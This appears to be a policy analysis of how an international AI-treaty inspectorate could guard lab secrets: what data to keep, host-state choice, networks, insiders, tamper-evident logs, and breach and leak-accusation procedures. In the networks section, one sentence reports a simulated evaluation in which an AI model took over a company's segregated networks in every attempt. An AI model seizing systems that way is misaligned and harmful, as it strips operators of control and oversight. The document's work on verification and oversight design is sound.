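| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well staff can lie |
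| National intelligence | Governments collect evidence with their own spies and sensors | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

They think that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. The last three need little preparation, but a cheat could probably get round the first three until research advances. This is awkward for anyone worried about theft, because the checks that could keep sensitive data inside machines aren't ready, and the ones that are ready rely on people and fill the files with names.

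Scher and Thiergart rely more on access, which technology could later partly replace. An inspectorate could open sooner under this plan than if it waited for better hardware, but the parties would have to reveal more to it in its early years, when its security would be least tested.

The draft treaty combines a technical body with separate verification by the United States and China. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The rationale is that neither power would trust a verdict it couldn't check itself, which is probably right. Yet the same article obliges the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would be relying on the whistleblower clause to override the data-sharing clause. The draft also allows anonymous reports, which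 would be safer for the engineer.

Another version of the treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, puts an international agency in charge of this work. Under *Article X*, the agency's own officials carry out challenge inspections and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and the article does not require the agency to give all its information to two governments. A majority of the agency's council can order an inspection. The American-Chinese version requires a unanimous council, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *Article IX* also has the agency interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, work that the American-Chinese version gives to the two powers. In that version, the researcher's own government may also oversee the interview,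 which could well discourage an honest answer.

The estimates of how soon the technology could be ready vary widely:

- Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, and new features inside the chips several years. They don't consider rules on data-centre computing verifiable today, but expect them to be after five years of serious effort.
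- The draft treaty's commentary adopts an outside estimate of two to five years for secure mechanisms inside chips, with weaker versions possible in months.
- Scher and Thiergart think that one design, which attaches a tamper-resistant processor to existing chips, could go through design and testing in under two years. They expect most other approaches to need years of research.

These forecasts are not fully independent, since Scher co-wrote all three and Miles Brundage worked on both the Harack and Baker papers. All three also assume a level of government effort that does not yet exist.

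### Proving a violation with little on file

A body that keeps almost no data might know that a state had cheated but be unable to show it. Other governments would have to decide on sanctions or harsher measures based on a "no" result from a sealed machine. The accused government would say that the test was faulty or rigged, and the inspectorate would have no records to use in its reply.

Storing other people's secrets doesn't always help an inspectorate, though, because it often can't use them in public. The IAEA published none of its evidence that Iran had the agency's documents.

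The inspectorate can also prove some violations without revealing any secrets. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation, and that inspectors can presume that a state is hiding something if it refuses, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This allowed the IAEA's Board to refer Iran to the Security Council without proving that Iran was building a bomb. If a developer has given the inspectorate a fingerprint of a log and then can't produce the log, every member can see that the developer has broken the rules.

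This works less well against a developer that cooperates fully and presents false records that agree with one another. For disputes that machines can't settle, Harack and colleagues would bring in human assessors, who would look at data the developer had agreed to show and report a single yes or no. They also consider flags that observers could watch from outside the building. But governments asked to punish a major power will want reasons as well as a verdict. For the most serious accusations, an agreement could let a small panel approved by both sides see the original files and write a reasoned judgment. The developer would lose some secrecy in rare cases, but the inspectorate would not have to store everyone's secrets all the time.

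### Matching the data to the option

With today's technology, central copies make sense mainly for information that rival governments already have. Most other lab data could stay with the developer, where inspectors would read them and keep a cryptographic commitment (a "fingerprint" in the table). Developers would have to keep the originals for a fixed period. Confidential computing and a shared data centre could later replace some of the inspectors' visits.

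| Lab data | Where the originals stay | What the inspectorate keeps | What verification gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of the largest data centres | With the inspectorate | A full copy | Almost nothing |
| Register of smaller and military sites | With the government that owns or licenses them | A fingerprint of each entry, plus the entries it has opened | Certainty about the entries that nobody has opened |
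| Computing logs | With the developer | Fingerprints taken at regular intervals | Re-analysis without the developer's help |
| Training code and methods | With the developer, where inspectors read them | A fingerprint and a short finding | A second look by someone who wasn't there |
| Model weights | With the developer, until a trusted shared data centre exists | A fingerprint | Surprise tests of old models |
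| Results of dangerous-capability tests | With the developer | Pass or fail, the date, and a fingerprint of the full record | Detailed comparison between developers |
| Security arrangements | With the developer, where inspectors see them | Pass or fail, with no description of weaknesses | An easy way to check that the developer has fixed old faults |
| Names of researchers for interview | With the few staff who arrange the interviews | The names, until the case closes | The chance to go back to the same people years later |
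| Whistleblowers' names | With the whistleblowers, who report anonymously | The report without the name | Most follow-up questions, and the ability to protect someone it cannot identify |

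## Protecting the inspectorate and answering a breach

Even if an AI inspectorate keeps little more than fingerprints and short findings, its inspectors will have read training code and its outside evaluators will have handled models. Spies will want what these people know and carry as well as what the files contain. The founders should choose the headquarters first, because it will be hard to move later, and then build the defences. They should also agree on how to respond to a breach before the first file arrives.

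### Choosing the host state

A verification body can hire guards and buy firewalls, but it depends on its host state to track, identify and expel foreign spies. The Dutch did this for the OPCW in 2018, when they followed four men from an airport, identified them with help from a friendly intelligence service and put them on a plane home. The Dutch defence minister said the Netherlands, as host, bore "a particular responsibility" to let international organisations work safely and freely, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

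A good host therefore needs a service that constantly watches foreign intelligence officers, partners abroad who pass on tips, and a government willing to expel a great power's officers and accept the consequences. Rival members of the inspectorate also have to trust the host. That trust is hard to combine with useful partners, because the services with the best ones usually belong to an alliance. The Dutch told the EU and NATO about the operation on the day they made it public. China might be happy for the Netherlands to protect an AI inspectorate from Russia, but it would question whether anyone was protecting the inspectorate from the United States.

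The security service that protects the inspectorate can also spy on it. To guard a building, the service learns who enters, which phones are nearby and what strange traffic reaches the building's network, all of which a spy would want to know. The risk remains even in a neutral country. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which presumably thought a neutral supplier was safe. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known this since 1993.

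A host agreement can limit this risk. The host's officers would protect the streets around the building but have no administrator rights on the network inside it. The inspectorate would encrypt everything before it left the building, and technicians from rival members would search the offices for bugs together. The agreement should also set a deadline for warning the inspectorate of an attack. When the Dutch went public in October 2018, the OPCW did not say whether they had warned it in April. A host could promise to tell the head of security within a day, even while its own surveillance continued. They should also agree in advance who may let an attack run for a few hours to collect evidence, as the Dutch apparently did.

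Founders have three main options for the seat:

- **A leading AI power.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. Either could offer strong counter-intelligence, and many of the sites to inspect would be close by. But the host would control visas, phone lines and courts, and its rival would have little reason to hand over secrets or believe a verdict in the host's favour. That seems to me to rule out a single seat in either country.
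- **Two seats, one in each power.** This is fairer, but full copies in both places would let a thief choose the weaker building. Keeping each country's files at home protects their secrecy but makes it easier for that country's government to alter them. Storing the files at home and their fingerprints in the other country deals with both problems, because the fingerprints reveal nothing and expose any change.
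- **A neutral country.** Both powers could accept it, and neither would control the building. Few neutral countries have services that can stop American or Chinese intelligence, though, and fewer would want to expel officers of their largest trading partner.

I would choose a neutral seat for the staff and divide control of the files. The inspectorate can encrypt a file and split the key into three parts, keeping one in the neutral country and one in each of the two powers. Any two parts open the file, and one part alone reveals nothing. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting each part in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least two parts is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a key kept in one place. No government could lock out the others by seizing the part on its own soil. Two governments acting together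 could still open everything, and splitting the key doesn't stop someone from reading a file over an inspector's shoulder.

### What the OPCW spent after 2018

The OPCW's *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity* (2018) gives a rough idea of what protection costs. On 12 October 2018, eight days after the Dutch made the car park operation public, the Director-General asked members for €777,175 to set up a fund for cybersecurity, building security and business continuity (keeping the organisation working through a crisis). He cited new threats and internal auditors' critical findings about continuity planning, but did not mention the operation.

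By the following October, the OPCW had committed €499,965 of the €736,610 then in the fund, according to its *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity* (2019). A year later, it had committed or was committing all of the remaining €440,027, according to its *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cyber Security, Business Continuity* (2020).

By mid-2025 the balance had reached €4.1 million, again all committed or about to be. The OPCW (2025) then added €1.75 million for 2026, about 2 per cent of that year's €82.9 million budget. The published totals don't separate spending on computers from spending on buildings, but the members' main reason for adding the latest money was physical security. The OPCW had still not finished fixing the weaknesses exposed in December 2021, when demonstrators forced their way into its headquarters.

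In 2018, 2023 and 2025, OPCW members paid into the fund from budget surpluses. Most of these surpluses arise because some governments pay their dues too late for the money to be spent in the year it was meant for. This is an odd way to pay for security, since the fund would have much less money if everyone paid on time. An AI inspectorate would do better to reserve a fixed share of its budget for security and bar members from spending it on other work.

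Day-to-day security costs more than the fund. The OPCW (2023) raised the budget of its confidentiality and security office from €3.78 million in 2023 to €4.42 million in 2024, about 5.5 per cent of all spending. The office grew from 36 posts to 44, mainly so that its own guards could replace private ones, who had become more expensive and less reliable.

The OPCW has been slower to act on what its auditors found. They examined who could open files on its Security Critical Network, which holds confidential information, and how well the organisation logged and monitored access. The audit covered January 2018 to June 2019, which includes the car park operation. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2020), the auditors made nine main recommendations, four of them critical. They did not publish the details, so the problems may not have involved the logs.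 If the logs were deficient, the Director-General's assurance in October 2018 that staff had found "no evidence" of a compromise is less reliable.

By the end of 2019, the OPCW had carried out only 57 per cent of the audit and evaluation recommendations made in the previous five years. The Director-General explained that some of the rest depended on funding or wider changes. In late 2023, more than five years after the Hague operation, the OPCW was about to replace its most critical networks with one that would separate sensitive data better.

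The OPCW also counts its own confidentiality breaches, and found 14 in 2022, none in the most serious category. A new inspectorate should expect about as many small breaches, most of them careless mistakes. The OPCW's target for 2025 was no more than 13. A target like that can discourage staff from reporting mistakes, so I would measure how quickly they report them instead.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets zero nominal growth for the IAEA, so its budget stays at the same number of euros regardless of inflation, even though demand for its services is rising. Security then has to compete with inspections for money. An AI inspectorate would be mistaken to treat the two as rivals, because confidentiality affects how much it gets to inspect. Krawec suggests that developers might be more willing to declare their hardware if the verification body kept the declarations private.

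### Networks, travel and outside evaluators

At headquarters, the inspectorate needs one network for email and the internet and another for inspection files, with no cable or wireless link between them. Rules inside a shared system give weaker protection. AISI's hardest simulated company kept its research network apart from its office network, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the company in all 12 attempts. If staff must move a file between the networks, two of them should do it together, using a machine that scans the file and records the transfer.

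Staff should never do sensitive work over Wi-Fi, which the GRU tried to attack from a hotel car park. The office can keep a wireless network for visitors and phones if nothing valuable is connected to it.

Inspectors are harder to protect because they work in buildings the inspected party controls. In May 2011 three diplomats told the Associated Press that the IAEA was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops (Inquirer Technology, *Diplomats*, 2011). One said some incidents in the first three months of that year were certain and others only suspected. The agency declined to comment, and the story contains no technical evidence.

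The inspectors took precautions. They had to leave their phones behind when they toured enrichment plants, so they put them in seamless paper envelopes and wrote across the seal. They sealed their laptops the same way or locked them in bags. Sometimes they also left laptops in hotel rooms after work. The diplomat who gave the fullest account claimed the Iranians had found ways around these measures, but he had no details.

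Olli Heinonen, who had recently left the IAEA, where he was head of safeguards, thought a thief would learn little from the devices. The laptops were encrypted and the phones held hardly any sensitive material. He suspected the aim was to plant spyware that would infect the agency's network when the inspectors got home and send out files.

If Heinonen was right, even a laptop that holds no data can do damage. An AI inspectorate should therefore issue a clean laptop for every trip, loaded only with the file for that visit. On return, the inspector would hand it to a laboratory that copies out the notes, checks the machine for tampering and wipes it. The laptop would never connect to the internal network. Inspectors would carry their own mobile connection and avoid hotel Wi-Fi, which the GRU exploited in Rio and Lausanne.

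AI developers will have a similar worry and may refuse to let an inspector's laptop near their training code. One compromise is for the developer to supply ten identical new machines. The inspectors choose one to use and take three others away to dismantle. If the developer had tampered with five of the ten, there would be only an 8 per cent chance that all three dismantled machines were clean. If it had tampered with just one, the inspectors would be quite likely to miss it, but they would have only a one in ten chance of using it.

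Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. According to Iran Times, diplomats in Vienna complained in 2012 of a campaign of intimidation in which inspectors faced protests in Tehran and warnings that Iran could hold them responsible for future sabotage. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, says the IAEA protested in 2021 over security incidents involving its staff at an Iranian facility. Iran attributed the incidents to tighter security after events at one of its sites, and the agency reported no more of them after the protest. Inspectors should travel in pairs and report pressure the same day, and the inspectorate should be ready to complain publicly.

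Outside evaluators need to meet the same security standards as headquarters, since the GRU planned to target the Spiez laboratory straight after the OPCW. The inspectorate should keep a list of every organisation that holds its data, audit each one at short notice, and withdraw accreditation from any that fails. Small testing companies may not be able to afford this level of security, but they could work on the inspectorate's own machines in its building, which would also leave one fewer place to defend.

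### Insiders

Security that works against hackers may do little against a spy on the staff. In June 2022 the Dutch general intelligence service announced that it had stopped a GRU officer from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had recently opened an investigation into war crimes in Ukraine. He had lived for years under a false Brazilian identity. The Dutch refused him entry in April and sent him back to Brazil.

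The court does not verify arms agreements, but he could have tried the same approach at a body that does. An intern may not see many secret files, but he gets a pass, an email account and colleagues who trust him. Access should therefore depend on the task rather than the job title. An employee would get access to the files for one case and lose it when the case closed, and two people would have to approve opening the most sensitive files.

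The case also shows how much vetting depends on the host. If the host checks every recruit, its intelligence service gets a complete staff list and an informal veto over rivals' nationals. I would let the host object to a candidate within a fixed time and explain its objection to a small panel with members from both sides. The inspectorate would still lose some good candidates because of suspicions that nobody could test.

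Pay is a larger problem for an AI inspectorate than for the bodies it would copy. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at the bottom of that range, 50 engineers would cost $25 million a year, roughly a quarter of the OPCW's budget.

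Low pay makes inspectors more likely to leave for a company they have inspected, taking what they know with them, though it does not turn them into spies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years' service. Such a limit has some value because it stops staff from growing too close to those they inspect. An AI inspectorate probably loses more from it, because each departure sends someone who has read several companies' training code back into the job market. I would let specialists stay for a whole career and pay close to market rates to the few who read code.

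### Logs and marked copies

Even good precautions will sometimes fail, and the inspectorate then needs evidence of who had access.

The most useful evidence is a log that nobody can change undetected. Each time someone opens a file, the system writes an entry that includes the fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who later alters entry 500 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide this, they would have to rewrite every later entry. The inspectorate can expose such a rewrite by sending the latest fingerprint to all parties every evening, since the rewritten log would not match the fingerprints they hold.

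An access log could show each inspected party every opening of its own files, with the time, the reason and a staff number. The log should not reveal the employee's name, because a government that knew who was reading its file would know whom to recruit or threaten. A log can't record a conversation or a photograph of a screen.

A log of when the IAEA ordered its inspections would have helped with one of Iran's older claims. In 2012 someone attacked power lines that fed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordo. Iran said that the IAEA had called an unannounced inspection for the next day, and that this proved the agency knew about the attacks beforehand. IAEA officials initially called the charge absurd, according to Iran Times. If the log showed that the inspection was ordered after the attacks, that would suggest the inspectors were reacting to them. If it was ordered earlier, coincidence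 and advance knowledge would both remain possible, and an investigator would have to look at why the inspectors chose that day.

The inspectorate can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a report. If it writes two equivalent wordings for each of six places in the text, it has 64 possible versions (2⁶), enough to give each of 35 recipients a different one. Wording changes survive a photograph or retyping, unlike invisible marks in the spacing.

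Six marked places aren't enough if only part of the report leaks. A quoted passage containing three of them has only eight possible combinations, so four or five of the 35 recipients would share each one. Twenty marked places allow more than a million versions and make it more likely that a long quotation contains enough of them to identify one copy. But a journalist can remove the marks by paraphrasing, and two recipients can find them by comparing copies. Even when the marks identify a copy, its recipient may not be the leaker, because a hacker can steal an honest delegate's copy.

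Marking each government's copy would not by itself have stopped IAEA reports from reaching the press within hours. The members would also have to punish a government whose copy leaked, and governments that leak to the press themselves may not want such a rule.

### Deadlines, inquiries and naming the attacker

Some people need to know about a theft long before an investigator can explain it. The founders could set deadlines like these, counted from the moment staff confirm that someone took files:

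| Deadline | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Any whistleblower or researcher whose name the thief may have | That they may be in danger, and whom to call |
| 24 hours | The developer or government that owns the files | Which files the thief probably took |
| 72 hours | All other parties | What kind of data, and whether theirs is at risk |
| 30 days | The public | How the theft happened and what has changed |

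Early notice may alert an intruder whom investigators are still watching, and the first account of a breach is often wrong. The inspectorate could ask an outside panel for permission to delay the second and third deadlines by a few days, but nobody should be able to delay a warning to a person in danger.

That panel should exist before anyone needs it. OPCW member states elect a 20-person Confidentiality Commission for two-year terms, and its members serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. But the OPCW's security office provides the commission's secretariat, and the head of that office is also the Director-General's principal investigator. If the security office itself had failed, it would be helping to examine its own work.

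An AI inspectorate's panel should have its own technical investigators on contract and the right to read any log and question any employee. Any inspected party could bring it a complaint. The panel still couldn't search an embassy or compel a government to answer, so it should say when it lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion.

The founders should also decide when the inspectorate may name an attacker. The IAEA published no evidence when it accused Iran of collecting its documents, and Iran dismissed the charge as slander. The Dutch published theirs in 2018, which left Russia with little to say except that the trip was routine. I would allow the inspectorate to name a government only when three conditions hold:

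- At least two kinds of evidence point to it, such as seized equipment and network records, and they don't all come from one intelligence service.
- The outside panel has seen the evidence and considered other explanations, including a false trail.
- The accused government has had a chance to reply to the evidence itself.

Unless it can support an accusation, the inspectorate should publish how the attack worked and leave governments to name the culprit if they wish. This would sometimes let a guilty state escape embarrassment. But inspectors have to return to that state's laboratories the following month, and an unsupported accusation would make this harder.

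### Keeping inspections going

A leak accusation is also a convenient way to get rid of inspectors. The agreement should therefore state that neither a breach nor an accusation suspends it, and that a complaint affects only the kind of data in dispute. A developer that accuses inspectors of leaking its training code could refuse to show them new code for 30 days while the panel investigated, but it would still have to admit them to count chips.

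In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) said that, after a long gap in monitoring, it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material at the bombed sites in Iran. Inspectors who return after such a gap have to work out what happened while they were away.

In AI a much shorter gap could matter. About 375 H100 chips, which would fit in a moderately sized room, could perform 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at half their top speed. That is the level at which the draft treaty bans training runs.

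Remote monitoring can fill part of a gap in inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, and they recommend continuous monitoring for AI, with visits as a backup. During a dispute, sensors could keep recording power use and network traffic to sealed storage at the site and send out only digital fingerprints of the data.

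This works only if someone eventually opens the storage. In February 2021 Iran agreed to let IAEA cameras keep running at its nuclear sites but held on to the recordings. The agency still had not seen the recordings when Iran took the cameras down in June 2022. An AI agreement should set a date when the inspectorate may open the recordings and treat a refusal as a violation. Ideally, a third country would hold the recordings.

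### If a thief takes test results

Suppose an outside evaluator keeps detailed test records for 12 AI models until their cases close. One Monday, an alarm shows that someone used an employee's login over the weekend to copy the records for all 12. One record describes how an unreleased model helped testers plan part of a biological weapon.

1. In the first hours, security staff cancel the login and cut the affected machine off from the network. They leave it switched on, because turning it off would erase traces in its memory.
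2. Within 24 hours they tell the developer of the dangerous model, although they don't yet know who the thief is. The thief now knows which model is worth stealing, so the developer restricts access to its weights and watches outgoing traffic.
3. By the third day, the inspectorate has told the other 11 developers' governments and checked the records against fingerprints taken when each test ended. If they match, the thief copied the records without altering them. If one does not, the inspectorate repeats that test.
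4. Staff then find out whether the secret test questions were in the records. If so, they write new ones. Results from before the weekend stand, and they repeat any test run since, because a developer may have seen the questions.
5. Another accredited evaluator takes over the unfinished tests. Inspectors continue to visit data centres as usual.
6. After 30 days the panel publishes its report. If the evidence against a government falls short of the conditions for naming it, the panel describes the method and stops there.

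The developer will then probably ask who pays for its losses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its own staff. I doubt a company with a model worth billions would accept those terms, so the founders should set up a compensation fund or insurance before they ask anyone for data.

### If a developer claims that inspectors helped a rival

Suppose two inspectors read a company's training code at its offices in March. In June a foreign competitor releases a model that seems to use the same unusual technique, and the first company accuses the inspectorate of leaking the technique.

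1. The panel asks the company to describe exactly what leaked, in a sealed statement. A complaint that a rival "improved suspiciously fast" gives it nothing to test.
2. It applies the four-question test. The log shows that the inspectorate kept only a fingerprint of the code and a short finding, so a hacker could not have stolen the technique from its files. The two inspectors could still have remembered it.
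3. The panel looks for other sources, such as published papers and engineers who moved between the companies.
4. It asks the competitor to open its own earlier records. Like every developer under the agreement, the competitor has been giving the inspectorate regular fingerprints of its code. If the version it fingerprinted in January already contains the technique, the March visit can't have been the source.
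5. If the technique first appears in April, the panel interviews the inspectors and checks their contacts and finances. It will probably end with a verdict of "possible", and it should say so.

Meanwhile, the company can refuse to admit those two inspectors, and others take their place. It may also withhold new code for 30 days, but it must keep fingerprinting that code and allow the chip counts to continue. After 30 days, the inspectors return for the code, whether or not the panel has finished. If they can't get in, the inspectorate reports the company's government for non-compliance.
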